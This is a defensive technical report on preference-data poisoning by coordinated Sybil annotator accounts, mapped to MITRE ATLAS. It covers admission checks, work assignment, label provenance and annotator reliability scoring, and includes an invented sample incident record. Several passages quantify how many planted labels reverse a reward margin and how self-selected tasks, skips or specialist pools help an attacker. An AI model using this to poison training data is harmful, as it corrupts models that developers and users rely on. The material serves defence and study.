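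| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (T0010.002) | Initial Access | Realized | The accounts receive work and submit labels through the platform |
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence | Realized | Their choices of B on the target comparisons enter the training data |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | Impact | Demonstrated | The developer has to find, review and perhaps replace the labels |
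| Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) | Impact | Realized | A reward model trained on the labels performs measurably worse |

The last two rows are alternatives unless both kinds of damage occur. If the developer finds the accounts before training, only T0059 applies.

T0010.002 belongs in the record because it is the entry that explicitly mentions annotation work. MITRE's *Data* says that developers of private datasets often hire outside labelling services, and that an attacker can poison a dataset by changing the labels such a service produces. It does not distinguish between an intruder in the service's systems and a dishonest annotator, so the record must specify which one is meant.

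The first step depends on the attacker's route. If the attacker steals existing annotators' credentials, Valid Accounts (T0012) replaces T0021. If the attacker pays real annotators for the labels it wants, it doesn't need to establish or steal accounts, so the chain starts at T0010.002. If the attacker votes thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a user of a chat service, the chain can include AI-Enabled Product or Service (T0047), which covers access to a model through a product built on it.

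T0021 refers only to creating accounts with various services. It does not distinguish a Sybil attack from opening a single account, so the record's free text has to include the number of accounts and the evidence connecting them.

### The Tay case and the meaning of "Realized"

The best-known case study for T0020 is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it racist and offensive language, partly through its "repeat after me" command. Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours and apologized. MITRE breaks the attack into four steps: T0047 for access through Twitter, T0010.002 for the exploited feedback loop, T0020 for the skewed data and T0031 for Tay's resulting offensive replies.

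The Tay attack resembles preference poisoning in that a coordinated group exploited a system that learned from whoever took part, but the differences are larger. Nobody compared pairs of answers, there was no pool of paid annotators, and the attackers made no effort to hide. In some of the offensive output, Tay was only repeating what users told it to say, which requires no learning, although MITRE reports that Tay later produced such language unprompted.

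A second incident, VirusTotal Poisoning (CS0002), is more instructive for a defender. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files. Someone had submitted many altered copies of one program to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Several security vendors began to classify the copies as ransomware, even though most of the copies would not run. The researchers uncovered the manipulation by comparing the submissions, which all had the same compile time and shared between 74% and 98% of their code. A defender of preference data faces a similar task, since one Sybil account's labels may look ordinary until someone compares them with those of the other Sybil accounts.

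Neither incident involved a reward model or a paid annotator. T0020 covers poisoning of any training data, from chat messages to malware samples, so its Realized rating is not evidence that anyone has attacked preference labels. Preference poisoning would qualify as Feasible if judged only by the experiments on reward models, in which researchers simulated the attackers. The same caution applies to T0010.002, which is also rated Realized. Both incident records include it, but neither incident took place at a labelling service.

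However, the absence of a case study is weak reassurance. Tay's failure was public within a day, but a model's slight preference for one product might never be noticed, and a developer that discovered it would have little incentive to publish the finding.

### What the mitigations offer

MITRE briefly explains each link between a mitigation and a technique. The links for the techniques in the chain include the following.

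| Mitigation | Linked techniques | Use against false preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | T0020, T0010.002, T0059 | Direct: find poisoned data before training, then remove or repair it |
| Validate AI Model (M0008) | T0020 | Direct: test the trained model for triggers and other signs of manipulation, and watch for drift in the data |
| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | T0010.002 | Limited: a checksum reveals later changes to a file, but a Sybil label was false when it arrived |
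| Predictive AI Ensembles (M0006) | T0031 | Limited: several models trained on the same labels can all learn the same skew |
| Predictive AI Input Restoration (M0010) | T0031 | None: it cleans what users feed a finished model |
| Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (M0015) | T0031 | None, for the same reason |

The choice of technique affects the advice a reader finds. Someone who files the incident only under T0031 would mainly find defences against doctored inputs, such as images altered to fool a classifier. Under T0020, they would find the two mitigations that apply directly.

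Another useful mitigation is Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025), which means keeping a detailed history of where a dataset came from and how it has changed. For preference data, that history should include the account behind every label, or the developer won't be able to withdraw one account's labels later. For T0021, MITRE recommends verifying identities under M0019, but that measure covers people who use a finished model. An annotation platform needs its own identity checks when it admits annotators, a stage where account fraud is well documented.

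None of these entries gives a detection threshold. M0007 advises developers to detect poisoned data but doesn't specify how similar two accounts must be, or how many odd labels justify action. A universal threshold would be hard to defend, because the share of Sybil accounts needed to reverse a comparison depends on how often honest annotators agree.

ATLAS also lacks a quarantine procedure for labels. Under M0007, MITRE expects public dataset repositories to quarantine poisoned samples and labels before they list a dataset. Under Memory Hardening (M0031), it recommends quarantining or rolling back suspicious records in the memory of AI agents. In neither entry does MITRE specify who should review the material, what evidence should justify releasing it, or what to do about a model already trained on it. D3FEND does not fill these gaps, because MITRE has not yet defined any of the D3FEND artifacts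 that would link T0020 or T0031 to defences.

A developer can still use ATLAS to plan a test of its own defences. AI Red Team (M0035), which MITRE added in July 2026, sets out how to plan an authorized attack, run it and act on the results. Testers should agree in advance on when to stop, and afterwards remove their test accounts and any data they changed. For a preference dataset, this means marking every planted label so that none reaches training. The developer may not find a ready-made scenario for this test. MITRE (2026) reports that the first scenarios from its Secure AI project included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads.

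### A sample incident record

The invented record below applies these entries to the running example. Work is assigned at random, and the developer has collected the labels but has not yet trained a reward model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Suspected, under review |
| ATLAS release | 2026.07 |
| Dataset | 20,000 comparisons with one label each, from 100 accounts |
| Accounts | Five, which share a payment destination. The platform found the link before anyone examined their labels. |
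| Observation | The five accounts chose B on all 20 of the comparisons about one product that they labelled. The other 95 accounts chose B on 114 of 380 (30%). |
| Probability by chance | About 3.5 in 100 billion, if the five accounts chose independently and at the same rate as the others |
| Sybil share, if confirmed | 5% of all labels and 5% on the target comparisons |
| Techniques | T0021: probable. T0010.002: probable. T0020: suspected. T0059: provisional, because the labels need review. |
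| Techniques not assigned | T0031, because no model has learned from these labels |
| Estimated effect if the labels stay | The reward margin on the target comparisons falls from 0.85 to 0.69, and A still scores higher |
| Other explanations | Members of one household who share a bank account and a taste, or who discussed their answers |
| Action | Quarantine the five accounts' labels until the review ends |

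The platform had a reason to pool these five accounts before it knew how they had voted, because they shared a payment destination. If an analyst had instead searched 100 accounts for the five that most favoured B, the same probability would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because some group will always look extreme.

T0020 remains "suspected" because poisoning implies intent. The accounts' labels agree, and the payment data suggests that the accounts are connected, but five relatives who like the same product could produce both patterns. If the developer later finds that an earlier reward model was trained on labels from these accounts, it should add that model's results on the target comparisons to the record.

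## Admitting annotators and assigning work

The platform in the sample record could connect the five accounts because it knew where their pay went. A platform has to collect that kind of evidence when it admits annotators. How it then assigns work determines how many target comparisons one party's accounts can reach, and whether anyone can later compare those accounts' choices.

### The trade in annotator accounts

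People already buy, sell and rent accounts on annotation platforms. Reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers followed Facebook and WhatsApp groups for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Sellers in these groups offered verified accounts on Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI, and on competitors such as CrowdGen and Prolific. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members. When the reporters posed as a resident of Spain, a man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the resident's personal details to open an Outlier account in that name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID.

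The motive in these groups is pay. Outlier sets its rates by country, so the same work earns more through a Canadian or Italian account than through a Kenyan one. Some workers try to buy a foreign account. Others use someone else's and split the earnings with the owner. One man in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half.

Most of the figures on scale come from the sellers, who are unreliable sources. One claimed to get ten accounts a day through verification. Another took $100 from the reporters for an account, then demanded $50 more and never handed it over, so a count of advertisements would overstate the number of working accounts. A third man said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Even if that is true, 40 accounts would be a negligible share of the roughly 900,000 freelancers that Outlier reportedly uses.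 But on a single project with fewer than 140 annotators, they would exceed the 28.6% share that reverses the reward margin in the running example.

Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The annotation companies ban reselling and say they have safeguards against it, but Business Insider saw internal documents showing that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. Fortune (2025) also reported on Facebook groups that traded Uber and DoorDash driver accounts.

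Bad labels can also come from people working under their own names. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation into a project Scale AI ran for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors who were supposed to be experts submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager told Inc. that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some contributors came back after being caught. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That reply concerns what reached Google, so there could still have been a great deal of spam on the platform.

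The people in all these reports wanted money, and none of them seems to have cared what a model learned. There appears to be no confirmed public case of Sybil accounts poisoning a production reward model. The trade in accounts still matters to a defender, because a manipulator could buy from the same sellers and because the developer no longer knows who is labelling once an account has been transferred. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting and that the company monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts where necessary.

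### What each admission check costs

Admission checks target the first step of the attack, which ATLAS lists as Establish Accounts (T0021). A check works well against Sybil accounts if an attacker has to spend the time or money it requires again for every account, while an honest person spends it only once.

| Check | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest worker |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Cents to a few dollars per account | Very little |
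| Identity document and face video | A willing or impersonated person for every account | Sensitive data in a company's hands, and exclusion for people without accepted papers |
| Payment details | A separate payee for every account, or a visible link between accounts | Little, except for relatives who share a bank account |
| Device and location | Separate equipment, and the risk of a visible link | Monitoring, and false alarms over shared computers or travel |
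| Probation | Ordinary work on every account before its labels count | Delay, and lost income if the trial work is unpaid |
| Limits on new accounts | Waiting, or the price of an older account | Less work for newcomers |

Phone checks are the easiest to price. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing a text-message check with a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, the average was $4.93. Twenty-nine accounts would cost about $7.50 with US numbers and $143 with Japanese ones. These averages are for social media and commercial sites, and an annotation platform asks for more than a phone number, but a phone check alone will do little to deter anyone.

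Requiring an identity document makes fake accounts far harder to create because each account then needs a person behind it. But the check ties the account to that person only at the time it is done. Someone can pass the check and then rent the account to another person, who does the labeling.

Payment details deserve more attention than they usually get. A party that runs accounts for profit or on a budget has to move money, and two accounts with the same payee are connected regardless of their labels. The connection may be innocent, as with the household in the sample record, so it justifies a closer look but not a ban.

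Location checks can badly hurt workers who aren't attacking anything. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes how Outlier demanded government ID and proof of location after a flood of new accounts from countries it had not approved. The new rules froze thousands of accounts, including those of Nigerian annotators who had worked there for months. The article is a short opinion piece, and those annotators had broken the platform's location rules, but that is weak evidence of the quality of their labels. Landymore reports that Scale AI's internal memos went further and called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, among them Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban changes whose preferences the model learns. It probably also increases the trade in foreign accounts, which exists because people in some places can't get the work, or the pay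 rate, under their own names.

Probation means that a new account labels for a while before its labels count. If the trial lasts 50 labels, a party with 29 accounts must produce 1,450 competent labels. This is tedious, but the party earns money from it if the platform pays for trial work. Probation catches people who can't do the job or don't try, but a manipulator who labels everything except the target honestly will pass. Probation also delays honest newcomers, and unpaid time is already a grievance in this industry. The news site bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over complaints that included unpaid queue time.

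Limiting the share of labels from new accounts is the only check here that caps the damage. If accounts less than three months old may supply at most 5% of the labels on any topic, fresh Sybil accounts can't push the margin in the running example below 0.69, however many there are. Fast-growing projects will find this limit hard to keep to. A freelancer told bianet that the workforce on her project had tripled, which would make two thirds of the annotators newcomers. The limit also doesn't stop older accounts from passing to new owners, and there is already a market for social media accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined more than 38,000 accounts listed on 11 marketplaces and attributes the trade partly to the time and effort buyers save.

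### The privacy objection

Accounts can change hands after sign-up, so a platform has a reason to repeat its identity checks and to monitor people while they work. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this kind of monitoring at Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands.

The complaints concern two practices, one of which is identity verification. Workers must submit an identity document and a video of their face to a company called Persona, and noyb says Outlier repeats these checks without explaining why, as reported in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. The group argues that the checks are disproportionate to their purpose and break the rule in EU data protection law (the GDPR) that a company should collect no more data than it needs. In a statement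 quoted in The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, it said that Outlier "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money". Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* adds that, according to noyb, Persona can also collect device information, location, addresses and credit data.

The complaints also describe up to 19 trackers on the platform. Some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and others belong to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none got an answer.

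Scale AI rejected the claims a day later as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly, and that workers know about and consent to these practices, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. A separate tool, which workers switch on themselves, records the screen on certain projects. No regulator had found any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) reviewed the dispute in early November in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

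Popular AI also compared the reply with Outlier's notice on screen monitoring, in which Scale AI gives "legitimate interests", not consent, as its legal ground. That ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. A worker's click on "agree" therefore doesn't settle whether the screen tool is legal, which depends on whether preventing fraud and protecting clients requires this much data.

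The practices differ a good deal in how useful they are to a defender. Repeated face checks help against rented accounts because they test whether the person working is still the one who signed up. A platform could still run them less often, for example at random intervals or when an account's behaviour suddenly changes, and tell workers the reason. Advertising trackers don't help find Sybil accounts, so a platform can remove them without weakening its defences. Keystroke records might reveal a script or a change of operator, but collecting them means watching everyone closely.

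Storing biometric data puts workers at risk because they can't change their faces if the data leaks. bianet reports that workers brought class actions against the annotation company Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews and facial biometrics. Automated checks also make mistakes that cost workers money. Under Outlier's notice, a single screen capture can in severe cases lead to a suspended account or withheld pay.

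A developer who buys labels rarely needs the raw documents and videos. The platform or the verification company can keep them and give the developer only the results, such as the date an account last passed a check or the fact that two accounts share a payee.

### Random assignment and caps

Random assignment limits how many target comparisons an attacker can label, without requiring any personal data. In the running example, the five accounts would get about 20 of the 400 target comparisons on average. About 95% of the time they would get between 12 and 28, far short of the 115 labels needed to reverse the margin.

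If annotators choose their own tasks and honest workers reach a quarter of the target comparisons first, the five accounts can take the other 300. Only 17.5% of the target labels then favour A, and the margin drops from 0.85 to −1.55.

Some commercial projects hand out work on a first-come, first-served basis. The freelancer who spoke to bianet spent hours refreshing her screen, hoping for an unclaimed task, and tasks disappeared within seconds. This arrangement is most dangerous when annotators can see what a task is about before they accept it.

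A skip button gives annotators back some choice over what they label. Honest annotators need one because some prompts are broken or outside their knowledge. But with unlimited skips, an attacker can pass over tasks until the comparisons they want appear. If skips are limited to 10% of the tasks shown, an account that submits 200 labels sees about 222 tasks, of which four or five concern the target, and the five accounts together can label at most 22 target comparisons on average. With a 50% limit, they could label 40. The platform should therefore limit skips, record them, and send skipped comparisons to other annotators.

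Specialist pools can raise the Sybil share on a topic even when the platform assigns work at random within the pool. Developers often restrict medical or legal comparisons, for example, to annotators who have shown that they qualify. If only 20 of the 100 accounts qualify for the target topic and the five Sybil accounts are among them, the Sybil share on that topic is 25%. The margin falls to 0.10, and one more Sybil account in a pool of 20 would make it negative. Identity and qualification checks are therefore most worthwhile in small pools, and a developer with a limited budget for them should start there.

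If a project has to let annotators choose their tasks, caps can replace some of the lost protection. A per-account cap limits how many labels one account may contribute in total. It should count labels rather than tasks, because a single ranking task can produce dozens of labels. The cap will also conflict with incentives to work fast. Thomas Le Bonniec of the research collective DiPLab, who studied Outlier for two years, said that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. In the running example, 200 tasks is an account's whole contribution.

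Capping each account's labels per topic protects the target comparisons better than capping its total. A total cap of 200 offers little protection, because one account could supply 115 labels and stay well below it.

| Most target comparisons one account may label | Most that five accounts can label | Sybil share on the target | Reward margin | Accounts needed to reverse the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
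| 20 | 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 6 |
| 8 | 40 | 10% | 0.53 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5% | 0.69 | 29 |

The cap of 4 gives the same protection as random assignment, but it would require each of the 100 accounts to label exactly four. A cap of 8 is more practical because it would limit only about two accounts in 100 if honest annotators took tasks as they came.

Topics are hard to define for a cap because the developer doesn't know what the attacker is targeting, and can only sort prompts into subjects and cap each one. Suppose the 400 comparisons about one product sit inside a category of 4,000 comparisons about consumer goods. An account with 200 labels would expect 40 in that category, and a cap of twice that number allows 80. Two accounts could use all their allowed labels on the one product and reverse the margin. Narrower categories avoid this but are more work to maintain. Caps are therefore second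 best, and a project that can assign work at random should do so.

### More labels per comparison

The usual response to doubtful labels is to collect several for each comparison and take the majority choice. The table shows the chance that the majority does not choose A, with and without a 5% Sybil share, if assignment is random and Sybil accounts always choose B.

| Labels per comparison | Honest people choose A 70% of the time: no Sybil accounts | With a 5% Sybil share | Honest people choose A 95% of the time: no Sybil accounts | With a 5% Sybil share |
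|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 26.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 21.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Collecting three labels per comparison works well where nearly everyone agrees, but it gives less protection on contested comparisons, which need it most. Where nearly everyone agrees, Sybil accounts raise the error rate by about two percentage points with three labels, compared with almost five with one. On contested comparisons, the majority is right more often than a single label, but the error added by Sybil accounts grows from 3.5 points with one label to 4.5 with three and 4.9 with five. When honest people split 70 to 30, many votes are close enough for one planted label to change the result.

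Majority voting doesn't change the tipping point either. With three labels per comparison, the majority still turns against A once the Sybil share on the target passes 28.6%, because voting only increases the lead of whichever side is ahead. At a Sybil share of 40%, a reward model trained on majority verdicts would settle at a margin of about −0.48 on the target, worse than the −0.32 it reaches on single labels. Training on all three labels individually brings neither the benefit nor the harm of voting, since the fraction of labels for A stays the same.

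With a budget of 20,000 labels, a platform can label 20,000 comparisons once each, but only about 6,667 three times each. Assigning comparisons at random keeps connected accounts apart most of the time. If three different accounts label each comparison, drawn at random from a pool of 100 that includes five Sybil accounts, two or more Sybils label the same comparison only 0.6% of the time. If annotators choose their own tasks, the Sybils can pick the same comparisons and outvote an honest annotator. A platform can reduce this risk by drawing the labels for each comparison from accounts with different payees and sign-up dates, and from different vendors if it uses several.

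### Shared items

Repeated labels also let a developer compare accounts. When each comparison gets only one label, no two accounts label the same comparison. The developer can still measure how often each account chose the flattering answer, but can't check whether two accounts make the same unusual choices on the same material. Tests for groups of coordinated accounts need accounts to share comparisons, so the developer has to plan that overlap before labelling begins.

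Shared items, which are comparisons that the platform deliberately gives to many accounts, create overlap between accounts with a modest share of the labels. If 100 accounts each label the same 20 shared items among their 200 tasks, every pair of accounts has 20 items in common. Those items use 2,000 of the 20,000 labels, or 10%, and the dataset shrinks from 20,000 distinct comparisons to 18,020. Labelling every comparison three times is a much less efficient way to create overlap, because it reduces the dataset by two thirds and gives an average pair of accounts only about four comparisons in common.

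Shared items also let the developer estimate how honest opinion divides on a comparison, which a single label can't show. With 100 labels, the estimate is accurate to within about nine percentage points and shows how close the comparison is to its tipping point. In training, the developer should use only one of the 100 labels, picked at random, or give them all less weight, because otherwise 20 comparisons would supply a tenth of the training data.

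If every account gets the same shared items, annotators will soon recognize them, because annotators talk to each other. An attacker who can spot the shared items will answer those honestly. The developer can draw each account's 20 shared items at random from a larger pool, but the overlap between accounts shrinks as the pool grows. If each account gets k items from a pool of N, two accounts have k²/N in common on average, which is 10 for a pool of 40 and 4 for a pool of 100. Shared items should also look exactly like ordinary work and arrive at unpredictable times.

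The developer must also decide what the shared items are about. Only 2% of the comparisons in the running example concern the product. If the developer picks 20 shared items at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them concerns it, and the five accounts would then label all 20 like anyone else. It makes sense to reserve perhaps half of the shared items for subjects on which somebody has a reason to slant the labels, such as companies, products and candidates for office. This won't cover every target, but if a topic begins to look suspicious during labelling, the developer can send more shared items about it to both suspected and unsuspected accounts.

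### The record behind each label

These measures help a later investigation only if the developer can trace each label to the circumstances in which it was submitted. Recording six fields with each label is enough for most investigations.

| Field | What to store | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A code that stays the same for the life of the account | Measuring an account's share of the labels, and withdrawing them |
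| Time | When the task opened and when the label arrived | Spotting bursts of work, and separating labels from before and after a suspected change of hands |
| Task version | The instructions in force, and the order of the answers on the screen | Telling a change in the instructions from a change in the annotators |
| Assignment method | Random, chosen by the annotator, specialist pool or shared item, with any skips | Working out how many target comparisons the account should have received |
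| Vendor | The company that supplied the annotator | Seeing whether a problem is confined to one supplier |
| Dataset version | Every release of the dataset that contains the label | Finding the models that trained on it |

The assignment method is probably the easiest detail to forget, and it can change what a result means. In the sample record, random assignment meant that the five accounts could not have sought out comparisons about the product. If they had chosen their own tasks, they might have been five people who liked the product and picked questions about it. A reviewer who doesn't know the assignment method can't tell these cases apart.

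The vendor matters because large developers use many of them. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with 18 for Amazon alone. One person may hold accounts with two vendors, and neither vendor can see the other account. The developer can ask all its vendors to use the same secret key to convert payee details into codes. Accounts that share a payee then have matching codes, and no bank details leave the vendor. The codes are still personal data under the GDPR, so the developer has to protect them, limit how long it keeps them, and be ready to answer workers who ask what it holds.

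Vendors may delete evidence long before anyone asks for it. Scale AI states that it deletes ordinary screen captures from Outlier after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, that it may keep screen video for 90 days, and that it may keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. A preference dataset can stay in use for longer than any of these periods. The developer should therefore record the date and reason as soon as a vendor flags an account, because six months later the vendor may no longer have the evidence behind the flag.

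## Scoring each account's reliability

Once every label has an account code, a developer can score each account's reliability. The table below lists the usual measures from most to least expensive for the running example of 100 accounts with 200 labels each.

| Measure | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gold items per account | 2,000 labels, plus vetted people's time to settle the answers | Random clicking, misunderstood instructions | Anyone who answers easy questions honestly |
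| Agreement with others on 20 shared items per account | 2,000 labels | Random clicking, eccentric rules | Accounts that always give the popular answer, and groups that outnumber the rest |
| 15 repeated comparisons per account | 1,500 labels | Random clicking | Any fixed rule, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Time per task | Almost nothing | Scripts and skimming | Slow carelessness, and scripts that wait |

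### Gold items

A gold item is a comparison whose right answer vetted people have already agreed on. Suppose a careful annotator gets 95% of gold items right. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, they fail 0.3% of the time, and someone who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time. An annotator who answers half the items carefully and guesses the rest still passes 32% of the time.

Gold items have to be easy, because people can't agree on the right answer to a near-tie. They therefore test the comparisons that are hardest for an attacker to overturn. Liu and colleagues calculated that the obvious alternative, having an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's ordinary work, takes far too many labels. On three of four public preference datasets, a developer would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence. Far fewer were enough on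 the fourth, where one answer was usually clearly better.

Agreement rates separate careful annotators from random ones with far fewer labels when the comparisons have a clear answer. If careful annotators choose A 95% of the time, two of them agree on 90.5% of comparisons, while an annotator choosing at random agrees with either of them on 50%. If careful annotators choose A 70% of the time, two of them agree on only 58%, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell them from an annotator choosing at random. A company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

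Strict gold tests can also drive annotators away. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the political stance of Reddit posts, and tried an unpaid entrance test of ten posts. The first version, with a pass mark of 80%, produced no completed work. After the researchers relaxed the other entry requirements, 47 people took the test, 11 passed, and workers completed 20 of 1,600 tasks. The researchers then dropped the test. Someone with their own reasons for getting in would probably be more willing than an ordinary worker to take an unpaid test.

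### Agreement with the other annotators

For the main dataset, eight workers judged whether each post was pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. Even so, agreement in the first two full batches of 1,000 posts was lower than in the earlier trials, and the researchers found several prolific workers labelling posts without reading them. The approval requirement had not kept these workers out because many employers on the platform avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews.

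Rizoiu and colleagues then scored each worker by the share of their labels that matched the majority of the other seven workers. They removed workers who scored below 0.25 and had the affected posts relabelled. The figures below give the share of labels that matched the majority on each post.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, posts where at least five of eight agreed | 0.746 | 0.866 |
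| First batch, all posts | 0.671 | 0.757 |
| Second batch, posts where at least five of eight agreed | 0.710 | 0.908 |
| Second batch, all posts | 0.597 | 0.716 |

Part of the improvement is automatic, because removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement with the majority whether or not the majority is right. The higher figures also exclude the posts that divided workers most, and in the second batch the share excluded rose from 57% to 68%.

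The threshold of 0.25 is lenient. With three options, someone who picks at random matches the majority about a third of the time and would usually escape removal. A worker who always answered "neither" would score well, since 78% of the final labels were "neither". The researchers later accepted only workers who had scored at least 0.5 over 20 or more labels. These cutoffs don't carry over to preference data, where each comparison has two answers and random answers score about 0.5. A cutoff of 0.25 would catch only accounts that regularly oppose the majority, and some of those could belong to honest people with unusual tastes.

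### Repeated comparisons and pay

Showing an account the same comparison twice avoids this problem, because it checks each annotator's answers against their own earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In one public dataset, they found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

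Liu and colleagues give a formula for how often the two labels should match:

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of comparisons the annotator pays attention to, and δ is the share of those on which even an attentive person is effectively guessing. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive annotator matches on 95% of repeats, one who is attentive 80% of the time matches on 86%, and one who answers at random matches on 50%. Over 20 repeats, the expected numbers of matches are 19, about 17 and 10. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify the random annotator, but they can't reliably identify a moderately careless one, because chance alone moves the expected 17 matches by one or two.

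Checking whether an account makes the same choice when shown a comparison twice needs no expert, and it doesn't penalise honest annotators with minority tastes. In Liu and colleagues' calculations, this usually required inspecting fewer labels than expert checks did, especially when most comparisons were close. But their model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. A script that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, as is an account that always favours one product. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing exposes accounts that always click on the left, but it doesn't expose either of these.

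A developer can also tie pay to how consistently an annotator answers repeated items. Liu and colleagues compared a bonus for passing a set number of repeats with pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Both fall short of the ideal case, in which the developer can see an annotator's effort directly. With n repeats, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under steady pay. If those rates held for small numbers, going from 25 repeats to 100 would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its size under the bonus and 25% under steady pay. Either scheme would also reward a script that always picks the longer answer, so a developer should not pay for consistency alone.

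### Time per task

Platforms usually record how long each task takes, so this measure requires little extra work. A developer has to set the threshold according to the length of the text, since ten seconds is plausible for labeling two one-line answers but not two full pages. In the Reddit project, the first batch took three days, while the second, of equal size, took 14 hours and had lower agreement. That is only one pair of batches, but a sudden rise in speed is easy to detect and is a reason to look more closely.

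Speed is weak evidence against any one annotator, because experienced annotators are fast and a script can be programmed to delay its clicks. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast work. They also warn that time pressure encourages snap judgments, so a project that pays for speed will cause some of the careless work it is trying to detect.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority agreement gives every annotator's vote the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each observer's reliability without knowing the right answers. They applied their method to patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. Each observer has a table of error rates, which gives the probability that they record each possible answer when a given answer is right.

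The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between two calculations. The M-step fills in the tables from the current estimate of the right answers, which would only take counting if those answers were known. The E-step then uses the tables to work out the likely right answers. *DawidSkene*, a software documentation page from the data-labelling company Toloka, sets out both steps.

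Take three accounts, P, Q and R, that have all labelled four comparisons. The starting guess is the share of votes for A.

| Comparison | P | Q | R | Starting chance that A is right | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The M-step fills in the error tables. The starting chances that A is right add up to 2 across the four comparisons, so A and B are each expected to be right on two. P chose A on comparisons 1 and 2, so its rate of choosing A when A is right is (1.00 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. Its rate of choosing A when B is right is (0.00 + 0.33)/2, or 0.17.

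| Account | Chooses A when A is right | Chooses A when B is right |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Q | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The E-step uses these rates to update the probability that each answer is right. On comparison 2, P and Q chose A and R chose B. If A is right, the chance of those labels is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or 0.23. If B is right, it is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or 0.019. Both answers are equally common overall, so the chance that A is right becomes 0.23/(0.23 + 0.019), or about 0.93.

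A second round raises P and Q to 0.95 and lowers R to 0.53. Further rounds move P and Q towards perfect accuracy and R towards the accuracy of random guessing.

That may be correct, but the labels would look exactly the same if one person ran both P and Q, and R were the only independent annotator. The E-step multiplies the accounts' rates together, which is valid only if the accounts make their mistakes independently.

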